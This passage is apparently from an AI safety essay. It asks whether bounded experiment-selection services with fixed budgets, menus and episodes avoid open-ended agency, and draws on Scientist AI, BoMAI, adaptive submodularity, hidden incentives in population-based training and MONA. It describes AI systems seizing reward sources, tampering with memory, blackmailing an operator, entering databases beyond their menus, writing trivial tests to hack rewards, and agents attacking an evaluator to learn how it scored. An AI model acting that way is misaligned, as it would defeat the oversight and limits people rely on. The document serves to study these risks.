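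A fourth test, with one of the two reagents in a fresh culture, would settle the question. Information from outside the menu, such as the supplier's records of which bottles came from a faulty production line, might also settle it. But the service can't run the test or open the records unless a person adds a unit to the budget or an item to the menu. The staff may decide not to bother, since throwing away two bottles could be cheaper than another test.

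The formula gives the fourth test a score of 1 bit, the same as each of the three before it. The service stops at this point only because its developers put the budget outside the objective, in a part of the program that the selector doesn't control.

Real tests are sometimes wrong, so a fixed budget of tests provides less information. If each test gave the wrong reading one time in ten, it would yield 0.53 bits instead of 1. After three tests, about 2.4 bits of uncertainty would remain, and the culprit would be among the two most likely reagents only 73% of the time. The service would still stop, but it would have to report this much larger uncertainty for its answer to be accurate.

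### What each bound prevents

The service has six separate bounds, and each blocks a different kind of expansion.

| Bound | In the reagent example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of sixteen reagents is contaminated | Pursuing facts that nobody asked about |
| Menu | Group tests with the sixteen bottles | Inventing other ways to get data, such as entering the supplier's database |
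| Budget | Three units | Continuing because one more test would help |
| Horizon | The current run | Spending this run's tests on preparations for later runs |
| Memory between runs | Only what the staff enter as inputs | Carrying a plan from one run to the next |
| Authority to execute | A technician runs each test | Turning a high score into a physical event without permission |

The service needs a menu as well as a budget, because breaking into the supplier's database could cost almost nothing and would score a full bit. Even a menu with three entries can allow a wide range of actions if one of them is "run any program on the laboratory's computer".

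The bounds should also work even if no one understands what happens inside the predictor. Drexler accepts that deep-learning systems are opaque and may remain so, but argues that people can constrain them by restricting the resources and information that enter and leave them. In the reagent example, an ordinary accounting program could hold the three units and refuse a fourth request, whatever the reason for it.

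The limit on memory still allows knowledge to pass between runs, because the staff can read the log of one run and use its findings to set the starting probabilities for the next. *EvoBelief* includes a small test of how much earlier knowledge helps. In ten task instances, the system started with a law learned on other instances and was allowed no experiments. It named the right variable and earned half of the credit for knowledge, but without new measurements it never found the coefficients and completed none of the tasks.

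The limit on a service's authority to run experiments is the one most tempting to relax for convenience. *auto-psych* (2026) describes a system that studies how people judge randomness. It greedily picks stimuli by expected information gain across rival theories, using nearly the same scoring rule as the reagent service. The agent then puts the experiment online and recruits the participants itself, so unlike in the reagent service, a high score leads directly to an experiment on people.

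Drexler, however, distinguishes taking part in a process from guiding and monitoring it, which people can do from outside the loop. A technician could set the menu beforehand, have a robot run the three group tests overnight, and read the log in the morning. This is reasonable for bottles of reagent, because the worst possible result is a dead culture, but it would be much less reasonable if the menu included doses for patients.

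### Scientist AI's version

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a related design, a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Its world model generates causal theories and weights them by simplicity and fit with the data. Its inference machine uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of any given answer to a question.

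Research with this system runs in a cycle. The current theories determine which experiments would be informative, people carry out or simulate some of them, and the results are added to the data. The Scientist AI also serves as a guardrail by estimating the chance that a proposed experiment would violate some plausible reading of the safety rules. People can reject the experiment if that chance is too high.

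The proposal aims at fields with too many possible experiments to list, so it trains a generator to propose experiments instead of choosing from a menu. The generator favours the more informative ones. A separate network, trained on imaginary experiments, estimates the information gain. For each one, the system draws a candidate experiment, then a theory, then a result that the theory predicts. It divides the result's probability under that theory by its overall probability and takes the logarithm. The average of these logarithms over many draws gives the expected information gain.

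The reagent example shows why this works. When the system tests eight of the sixteen reagents, any culprit it draws implies a result with an overall probability of one half, so the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 1 bit. When it tests one reagent, the ratio is 16/15 in fifteen draws out of sixteen, which gives 0.09 bits, and 16 in the remaining draw, which gives 4 bits. The average is about a third of a bit, as before, and the system can calculate it without testing any real cultures.

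So a predictor without goals can estimate what an experiment is worth, which is the main thing the services reply needs. But this design measures information gain about the theories that explain the data, and unless people restrict those theories to a stated question, that comes close to information gain about the world in general. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) shows how broad such a target can be. Its argument for accuracy requires that, in the limit of endless observations, the data reveal everything observation can reveal about the true causal model. The paper makes this a condition on the data and does not give it to the system as a goal, which a selector would never finish pursuing.

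### Whether selection brings goals back

The 2025 proposal recognises that even a system that only answers questions can influence the world through the people who use its answers. If such a system aimed to maximise its long-term accuracy, it could do so by making the world more predictable. The proposal describes a similar danger in experiment design, where the AI might try to tamper with the sources of its information gain.

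A selector that uses the formula with a sound predictor should not choose to forge a result. A forged result would look the same whichever reagent was at fault, so it would carry no information about the question and score zero. Forgery is a greater danger if developers train the selector on the gain shown in the records, because a forged record would then earn a reward. The formula also doesn't protect against theft of genuine information, since the supplier's database really would identify the bottle.

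*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* responds to this worry with several safeguards. Training only adjusts the system's parameters to fit a fixed dataset, so the system gets no reward for changing anything outside the computer. It keeps no memory between queries. People exclude hacking from the scope of an experiment and phrase the query so that the imagined world excludes the AI's own computations. According to the paper, this should stop the AI from conceiving plans that would alter its code or surroundings, but the argument rests on the design and no experiment has tested it yet. Hacking is also much easier to exclude from a menu of experiments that people wrote than from the output of a generator that composes new ones.

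The ban on memory is harder to reconcile with research. According to the paper, someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. But an experimental cycle has to feed observations back, or nobody would learn from the experiments. In the paper's version, people run the experiments, so they can refuse one or end the cycle. A laboratory that automated that step to save time would have built much of the loop that the paper warns about, and the system's safety would depend on the guardrail and any other remaining bounds.

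Later work from LawZero, the non-profit that now develops Scientist AI, sets a more precise limit. Bengio and colleagues train the predictor to fit a fixed dataset "and not to resolve uncertainty any further than that". If people later observe the consequences of its predictions, those observations can enter only a larger dataset for a subsequent training run. The current run therefore gives the predictor no reward for manipulating which data people collect next. Any choice the system makes outside the predictor must follow explicit, audited criteria. Expected information gain is not among the paper's examples of acceptable criteria, but it can be written as a one-line rule, so it should be easy to audit.

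LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes this as keeping agency in explicit code around the predictor, where people can inspect it. The code can also withhold an answer. In one example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. An experiment-selection service would need the same check on its scores, because a ranked list of toxin recipes is dangerous even if nobody has tried them.

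Training might still produce a predictor with hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training starts, at any level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. They expect both quantities to be small, because the harms they consider would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries, and training gives no direct signal that favours such a pattern. However, they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice. The argument also doesn't cover harm from a single mistake, and in a laboratory one badly scored experiment might cause such harm.

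These safeguards cover only part of the system. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls. The 2026 proof covers one predictor behind a guardrail and leaves the safety of agentic systems built around it to future work. A program that uses the predictor to score experiments, sends the best one to a robot and puts the result into the next query would be an agentic system, even if the predictor had no goals.

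## How much is lost by choosing experiments within a fixed budget and horizon?

The reagent service has little foresight, for two reasons. Its selector is greedy, choosing each test for its immediate expected gain without planning later ones. Its objective also ends with the run, so nothing after the third unit counts. Developers can remove greedy selection and keep the end point, so that the selector plans all the tests its budget allows but nothing beyond them. The services reply depends only on the end point, so the losses from greedy selection count against it only if planning to the end of an episode can't recover them.

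*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of what greedy selection loses. The task is to divide a line from 0 to 1 as evenly as possible with two cuts. The best single cut is at 1/2, so a greedy chooser starts there, cuts again at 1/4 or 3/4, and ends with one piece twice as long as each of the others. Someone who plans both cuts together makes them at 1/3 and 2/3. Planning further ahead wouldn't improve this result, because nothing after the second cut affects it.

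### When greedy selection is good enough

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified a condition under which greedy selection provably comes close to the best possible plan. The condition is a form of diminishing returns. The expected benefit of a test must never rise as more results come in:

Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ ⊆ ψ′

Here e is a test, ψ is the record of results so far, and ψ′ is a longer record that contains everything in ψ. Δ(e | ψ) is the expected change in the objective from running e next. Golovin and Krause also require that this change is never negative. One of their examples is installing sensors one at a time when some may fail. A new sensor adds less when working sensors already cover most of the floor.

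Greedy selection can't fall far behind the best policy under this condition. Suppose the best policy for k tests has an expected value of V, and greedy selection has reached G so far. If the laboratory now ran the whole best policy on top of its existing results, it would end with at least V, so those k tests would together add at least V − G. Because returns diminish, no test is worth more later in that sequence than it is worth now. At least one available test must therefore add at least (V − G)/k now, and the greedy selector takes the best one, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of V, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

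So greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best policy's expected value. For a budget of three tests, the same calculation gives at least 70%. The best policy has the same number of tests, but it can plan all of them and has unlimited computing time. Golovin and Krause add that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction in general.

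A larger budget can make up for much of the shortfall. If the greedy selector gets ℓ tests and the best policy gets k, the selector is guaranteed at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/k) of the best policy's value, which is 86% with twice as many tests and 95% with three times as many. A weaker guarantee holds when scoring is imperfect. With an equal budget, a selector that always picks a test with at least half of the best available gain still achieves at least 39% of the best policy's value.

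### Which objectives meet the condition

Expected information gain in bits doesn't meet the condition even in the reagent example. Testing one bottle yields about a third of a bit when there are sixteen suspects, but a full bit when there are two. If the objective instead measures how much of the starting probability a test rules out, testing one bottle rules out about 12% on average at the start and about 6% when two suspects remain, so its value falls as the condition requires.

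Golovin and Krause prove that this second objective always has diminishing returns if the tests are free of error and the aim is to identify the one true hypothesis. The result also covers the reagent service's bit-counting formula, because both measures favour the most even split when every test has two possible results and the same cost. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, cite a result that greedy selection in this case needs on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many tests as the best policy, where p is the smallest starting probability of any hypothesis. For sixteen equally likely reagents the bound is 3.8 times, which is very cautious, because halving the suspects with each test takes four tests, the fewest possible.

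For some objectives, information measured in bits does have diminishing returns. Golovin and Krause chose greedily among 46 temperature sensors in a laboratory building to predict the temperature everywhere from a few readings. In their statistical model, the information from a set of sensors depends on where they are and which ones work, not on the temperatures they report. A surprising reading therefore can't make another sensor more valuable.

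The condition fails when tests are worth more together than separately. It also doesn't directly cover tests that change the thing under study, such as a laboratory test that uses up the last of a sample or infects a culture.

### The pointer test

Suppose a laboratory wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely. One of its eight assays reveals the answer and the other seven return coin flips, but nobody knows which one works. A ninth test, the pointer, identifies the working assay but reveals nothing about the answer. The budget allows two tests.

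A greedy selector gives the pointer a score of zero. An assay picked at random agrees with the true answer 9 times in 16, giving about 0.01 bits of information, so the selector runs an assay first. Its best second test is the pointer, which has a 1 in 8 chance of showing that the first assay was the working one. Otherwise, the laboratory learns only that its first result was random.

| Plan | Expected bits after one test | Expected bits after two tests |
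|---|---|---|
| Greedy: an assay, then the pointer | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Two-step: the pointer, then the working assay | 0 | 1 |

The two-step plan yields eight times as much information, and with a thousand assays it would yield a thousand times as much. The condition fails here because the working assay is worth 0.01 bits before the pointer identifies it and a full bit afterwards. Golovin, Krause and Ray prove more generally that choosing tests greedily by information gain can require on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best policy, where n is the number of hypotheses.

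The better plan still fits inside the episode, since it uses both tests on the stated question and doesn't need an aim that lasts beyond them. Gwern's argument assumed a horizon long enough to make exploration worthwhile, and here two steps are enough. With a third test, the greedy selector would also have succeeded, because it would run an assay, then the pointer, then the working assay if it hadn't already run it.

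A different score can solve the problem without planning. If the question includes which assay works, the pointer yields 3 bits and any single assay only 1/8 of a bit, so a greedy selector starts with the pointer. But widening the question can also lead to unnecessary tests. Suppose the staff only need to know whether the sixteenth reagent is the contaminated one, and they can test one bottle at a time. They can find out by testing that bottle. A selector that counts ruling out any bottle as progress gives all sixteen the same score, and if it tests them in order it will run about eight tests on average.

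Golovin, Krause and Ray designed a score that avoids both mistakes. It pairs hypotheses that imply different answers to the question and weights each pair by the product of their probabilities. A test eliminates a pair when it rules out either hypothesis, and the selector greedily eliminates as much weight as it can. In the pointer example, each hypothesis specifies which assay works and what each assay would show. After the pointer test, a pair survives only if both hypotheses have the right assay, which leaves 1/64 of the weight. Running an assay first would leave about a quarter of the weight. The selector therefore runs the pointer test first, even though it looks only one step ahead.

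This score meets the diminishing-returns condition. The 2010 paper claims that choosing experiments by this score costs at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the optimum, but the current text of *Adaptive Submodularity* gives a weaker, squared-logarithmic guarantee for such problems.

Greedy information gain did better in simulations than its worst case suggests. Golovin, Krause and Ray simulated 1,000 people choosing between lotteries, and tested how well different methods of selecting questions identified which of four economic theories described each person. An approximate version of their new score beat greedy information gain when the details of each theory were fixed, but information gain did marginally better in another simulation where those details were uncertain. Both methods beat random questions. Uncertainty sampling did worse than random questions when the simulated answers were noisy,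 so the choice of score seems to matter at least as much as the horizon.

### Planning to the end of the budget

Planning every remaining query exactly is rarely possible. Active search tries to find as many members of a rare class, such as compounds that bind to a protein, as it can with a fixed number of queries. The computation needed for exact planning grows as (2n)^ℓ, where n is the number of candidates and ℓ is the number of queries left. For 1,000 candidates, (2n)^ℓ is 8 billion with three queries left and about 10^33 with ten. In typical problems, exact planning can therefore look at most three queries ahead, according to *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018).

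The paper summarises a 2017 proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best policy's expected finds. The proof constructs problems where a small hidden set of items encodes the location of a large group of targets. An efficient algorithm is extremely unlikely to find the hidden set, and a policy that doesn't find it will almost certainly miss the large group. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) extends the result to many objectives, including ones that reward variety among the finds.

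This result also applies to an open-ended agent with the same number of queries. Giving the agent a goal that outlasts the search wouldn't make the secret set easier to find. But the proof is for the worst case, and it assumes that the algorithm can only query the probability that each item is a target, given the results so far. A system that could model why the items were related might do better, whether or not its task had an end.

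Jiang and colleagues' policy avoids most of the computation through the simplifying assumption that, after the next result, the selector will use all its remaining queries at once. A candidate's score is its chance of being a target plus the expected number of targets among the best remaining candidates once its result is known.

For example, suppose a laboratory has many unrelated compounds that each have a 50% chance of working. Another compound has a 30% chance, but if it works, each of its many relatives has a 90% chance, and if it fails, none of them works. With five queries left, an unrelated compound scores 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5. The 30% compound scores 0.3 + 0.3 × (4 × 0.9) + 0.7 × (4 × 0.5) = 2.78, so the policy explores. With two queries left, the scores are 1.0 and 0.92, and the policy takes the safer compound. The policy explores only when enough queries remain to use the result,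 so including the number of remaining queries in its calculation improves its choices.

Jiang and colleagues report that this policy typically did significantly better than earlier ones on data from drug and materials discovery. They also examine a loss unrelated to the horizon, which comes from testing in batches. Screening equipment can test 96 or more compounds at once, but then the result for one compound can't guide the choice of another in the same batch. They prove that, for some problems, the best one-at-a-time policy finds on the order of b/log T times as many targets as the best policy that queries in batches of b, where T is the total number of queries.

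### Learning to plan an episode

Another approach is to do the planning in advance. Foster and colleagues' system, Deep Adaptive Design, trains a neural network to choose each experiment from the record of the earlier ones. Each round of training simulates a whole run. The program draws a possible truth, the network chooses T experiments, a statistical model supplies the results, and the program adjusts the network to increase this quantity:

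I_T(π) = H[p(θ)] − E( H[p(θ | h_T)] )

This is the expected information gain of a whole run rather than of a single experiment. Here π is the network's policy and h_T is the record after the last experiment. Foster and colleagues prove that the total equals the sum of the expected gains at each step. A test that yields no information can therefore be worthwhile if it raises later gains enough, as the pointer does. The objective has no term for anything after step T.

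The table compares the total information gained by the network with that gained by methods that recalculate the most informative next experiment at every step. Ranges show lower and upper bounds where the exact amount could not be calculated.

| Problem | Experiments | Step-by-step method | Deep Adaptive Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating two hidden signal sources | 30 | 8.8 to 9.1 | 10.9 to 12.4 |
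| Measuring how a person values delayed payments | 20 | 4.5 | 5.0 to 5.1 |
| Estimating an infection rate | 4 | 2.08 | 2.11 |

The network gained at least 20% more information on the first problem and about 11% more on the second. On the third, the difference was about the size of the statistical error. Once trained, the network was also much faster, making all thirty choices for the first problem in about 0.05 seconds, compared with two and a half hours for the step-by-step method.

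Planning accounts for only part of the improvement. The step-by-step methods have to approximate the current probabilities after every result, and Foster and colleagues suggest that poor approximations may have made these methods perform worse. They therefore ran a two-experiment version with one source on a line, which is simple enough to calculate the best greedy choice exactly. The source is most likely to be near 0, so the greedy method measures there first. The signal depends only on distance, so this reading can't show which side the source is on, and the greedy method has to pick a side at random for its second measurement. The network measures first at about −0.4 and then to the right of that point. It gained more information in total than the exact greedy method, and only planning can explain that difference.

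Later systems keep the same basic arrangement. *JADAI* (2025) jointly trains a network that chooses the experiments and one that interprets the results. It then freezes both, runs a set number of experiments and returns a probability for each possible answer. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to language models that reason before they answer. It also describes a method in which developers divide a run's total score into a reward for each step and train a critic, a second network that estimates the run's remaining reward.

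These systems fit the services model well because the planning ability comes from training, and the deployed policy is a fixed program that runs for a set number of steps. But its choices are harder for people to check. Anyone can recalculate a greedy selector's score for a test, whereas a learned policy may choose a test with no immediate value because of what it makes possible later. A reviewer reading the log might struggle to tell useful preparation from a mistake or a step towards something nobody asked for.

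### What a fixed episode gives up

All these comparisons are between policies with a limited number of experiments, so they don't measure what a horizon beyond the episode would add. Some valuable work needs that longer horizon. Suppose a laboratory needs four tests to answer each of its questions, but with the work of ten tests it could build an instrument that answers any such question in one. For a single question, building the instrument takes the work of eleven tests, compared with four without it. A selector whose objective ends with that question won't build it, however well it plans. Over ten questions, the instrument would halve the work, from forty tests to the equivalent of twenty, and it saves work overall if there are at least four questions.

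People can recover this loss by making the run longer. If one run covers all ten questions, a good planner builds the instrument, but the system then works for longer and with more resources before its task ends. People can also keep the runs short and order the instrument as a separate task with its own budget, but then someone outside the runs has to foresee the later questions.

Reusable skills have the same structure. Foster and colleagues' network takes a lot of computation to train before the first experiment, but it can then be used for any number of participants in the same kind of study. Training it for one participant might not be worth the computation. The researchers justify the training by the many later runs, which no single run's objective includes.

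New questions are harder to deal with because nobody can estimate their value beforehand. If one of the cultures in the reagent tests grew twice as fast as normal, the service would not be rewarded for finding out why. An open-ended agent with a general interest in biology could start investigating that night. With the service, a person would first have to read the log, notice the odd culture and decide to ask about it.

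## Do fixed episodes remove the incentive to seek wider access and influence?

A selector whose objective covers only the current run has no reason to seek access, money or influence that would help only after the run ends. For example, it has no reason to acquire a second laboratory that would open next month. This is the intended benefit of fixed episodes in the services reply. One drawback is that the selector also has no reason to investigate a culture that grows unexpectedly fast.

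In symbols, at step j of a run with m steps, the selector chooses its actions to maximise

V = E[ r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_m ]

Here r_j is the reward at step j, and E averages over the possible results. For an experiment selector, the reward would be the information gained about the question. A plan that gives the selector control of the whole building at step m + 1 has the same V as a plan that doesn't, or a lower V if it wastes a test before then.

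This argument holds only for a selector that maximises V, and only for resources that arrive too late to help within the run. A critic can ask whether events outside the run could affect the rewards inside it, whether training produces a selector with such a short horizon, and whether wider access might increase reward before the deadline.

### A proof for an agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) give the most careful version of the argument in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They warn that a very capable agent trained to maximise reward could seize control of whatever supplies the reward, and then defend that control against people. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is meant to have no reason to do so.

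BoMAI runs on a computer that is sealed in a room with a human operator and has no connection to the outside. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens and fills in a reward of 0 for every remaining step. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize the current episode's reward. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then all of that episode's rewards are fixed, so changing the outside world can't increase them.

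Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this reasoning. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and two theories fit its experience equally well. The reward could be the number the operator types, or it could be the number stored in a certain cell of the computer's memory. The two numbers agree as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent acting on the second theory might persuade the operator to start a process outside that would later alter the cell, raising the reward for an episode that had already ended.

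The solution is to make the second kind of theory less likely from the start. Each theory is a computer program that predicts observations and rewards. It has unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and its starting probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a theory that needs ten extra cells starts out about a thousandth as likely. A theory in which outside events affect the current episode's rewards needs extra cells to track the outside world during the episode, while one in which only the room matters doesn't have to simulate the rest of the world until the door opens.

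The theorem concerns "benign" theories, in which an episode's rewards don't depend on any outside event that the episode's own actions caused. It states that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI plans only with benign theories from some point on. A separate theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would.

This result depends on several assumptions. The true description of the world must be among the theories BoMAI considers, which requires so many theories that Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable". The room must be sealed, and nobody can have tampered with the computer. The least familiar assumption is that every sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at game-playing agents on a public leaderboard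 and found that memory use rose with the size of the environment among agents scoring above the median. An extended version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), keeps the assumption and gives the evidence its own section. The evidence supports the general idea that modelling more of the world takes more memory, but it falls far short of establishing the exact claim the proof needs.

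The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it gives no time by which BoMAI will be safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends the rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but much less so for a general language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about the outside world before its first episode.

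### What changes in a laboratory

An experiment selector can rarely meet the requirement of a sealed room. When the reagent service requests a test, a technician goes to the incubator and returns with a result during the run. Each test therefore lets the selector affect the world outside the room, which in turn affects its score. A laboratory could put the bench, the incubator and the technician inside the room, and a simulation is effectively inside it already, but nobody can do this with a clinical trial. Where the room can't be sealed, the menu and the limit on authority to execute have to constrain the selector instead.

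BoMAI remembers every earlier episode and uses them all to predict the next one. The proof requires the agent's objective, but not its memory, to reset each episode. A ban on memory between runs may still be a useful precaution, but this argument doesn't depend on it.

An objective that excludes later benefits also excludes later harms. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside the room, and observe that it would have no incentive to call off the threat after getting its reward. They don't think this very dangerous, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could do nothing. A laboratory selector can cause later harm more directly. If its last test leaves spores in the incubator that ruin another team's work a week later, V is unaffected. The people who set up the service therefore have to exclude such a test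 from the menu or penalize it in the objective.

### Why exploration needs a limit

BoMAI doesn't choose its own experiments. It explores for whole episodes at a time, and during those episodes a human mentor picks every action. The probability of an exploratory episode is

p = min(1, η × IG)

where IG is the information that BoMAI expects to gain about the world and about the mentor's way of acting, and η is a constant. BoMAI begins with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn and p falls towards zero. The reagent service uses expected information gain to decide what to try. BoMAI uses it only to decide when to ask for help, and the mentor decides what to try.

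*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the clearest reason for this arrangement. Much reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. The paper drops this assumption and examines "asymptotically optimal" agents, which, in any world a computer could simulate, eventually do as well as anyone could from their current position. If no course of action in the real world brings nearly maximal reward forever, then every event either happens to such an agent or passes permanently out of its reach. One such event is the agent's own destruction. If the agent can no longer bring that about, it has probably lost most of its other abilities too, which is why the title includes "incapacitated".

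The proof depends on the fact that such an agent can never finish exploring. Suppose it tries some sequence of actions a thousand times and then gives it up for good. Some simulable world matches the real one up to that point, but there the next attempt would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every simulable world can't ignore that possibility, so it keeps retrying every sequence. If one of those sequences has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

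One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward, weighs such possibilities by their probability. The paper notes that AIXI may likewise decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, and describes this as reasonable.

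The theorem doesn't apply to the reagent service, which isn't required to find the best possible policy and leaves most questions unanswered and most experiments untried. But the protection comes more from restricting the service to a menu of experiments than from ending each run. If a service composes new experiments for every run, and each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something irreversible, the chance of at least one such event over 1,000 runs is about 63%.

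Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative agent, Mentee, which also leaves exploration to a mentor. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues accept that a mentor who could recognise every risky action would do better to let the agent act and step in when necessary. But they worry that people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are too complicated to think of, and that people might not recognise the danger if a machine proposed one. This is a good reason to prefer a menu that people wrote over a generator whose proposals people approve.

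### How training can lengthen the horizon

BoMAI maximises the reward of one episode because its designers define it that way. Developers of a practical selector would more likely train several versions, measure their performance and keep the best. This process can favour behaviour that the episode's objective does not reward.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that change the data they will later receive. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its readers better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. By this definition, the incentive to acquire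 resources remains when episodes are fixed, since the resources would still improve the scores of later runs, but it is hidden from a learner that sees only one run at a time.

Their experiments tested whether such incentives stay hidden. In one, a program predicts two quantities at each step, and the best prediction for both is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at that step, but makes the other easier to predict at the next. A program that learns only from its present error should never do this.

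In the second experiment, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward at each step depends on both its previous and current moves.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

An agent that defects always gains half a point immediately and loses a whole point at the next step. If it counts only the present reward, it should therefore defect every time, although it would average −1/2 by doing so and 0 by always cooperating.

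Simple learning methods behaved as intended in both experiments. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The individual learners were as short-sighted as before, and the measure of success was the same. But with large populations, the learners often began to make the false prediction and cooperate with their future selves. A learner that happened to invest in the future did better by the time the outer loop compared results, so the outer loop copied it.

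A third experiment simulated a news service. Readers became more interested in whatever the recommender put at the top, and they used the service more or less depending on how well it suited them, so some drift in the readership was built in. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests shift faster and further and the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Less accurate ones caused less drift with the outer loop than without it. If this pattern is general, a test on a weak system could miss the problem.

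Krueger and colleagues did not test experiment selectors, but a selector's choices determine its later data even more directly than a recommender's do. In the laboratory that could build an instrument to speed up its later work, a selector that builds it during the first run does badly on that run's question but beats its rivals over ten questions. If developers compare versions by their totals after ten questions, they will keep the one that builds the instrument, even though each run's objective gave it no credit for that.

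The laboratory may be glad to have the instrument, but the same comparison would favour a version that left itself a password, or one that discouraged difficult clients. Suppose a service chooses which hospital scans radiologists should label, and it neglects scans from hospitals with old equipment. Those hospitals get poor results and leave. The service's average accuracy then rises because only the easy scans remain, and developers who tune it on several months of accuracy figures would unknowingly select for this behaviour.

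Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's investment goes to another. In the first two experiments, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the simulated news service.

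A more dependable remedy is to train selectors on independent runs. Deep Adaptive Design does this in simulation, so nothing the network does in one run can make the next one easier. Training on a working laboratory's records lacks this independence, because each run starts with the equipment, samples and clients that earlier runs left.

### Access that pays off before the deadline

A selector whose horizon is a single run can still gain from wider access during that run. The reagent service would benefit from entering the supplier's database even in a short run, and a tight budget makes the database more attractive because the legitimate tests run out sooner. Information about how someone will judge the work can be valuable in the same way. The evaluation group METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the OpenAI agents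 that attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026 seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

Developers can shorten the horizon further, from the whole run to a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this as a defence against reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were interested in hacks that need several steps, where an early step that looks harmless makes a later one pay. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximise

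r_i + E[ γ·r_(i+1) + γ²·r_(i+2) + … ]

where r_i is the reward for the present step and γ, which is at most 1, sets the weight of later rewards. This passes credit for a late success back to the early steps that made it possible. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action to maximise only

r_i + a_i

where a_i is an overseer's judgement, without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The system can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this objective, an agent choosing an action has no incentive to control any later state or reward. It does still have an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive.

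They compared the two methods in three settings, using exactly the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which a poor program could pass. Its recorded reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA recorded a lower reward and wrote better programs. (To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the model to behave like a bad programmer, which they think affected its learning in subtle ways.)

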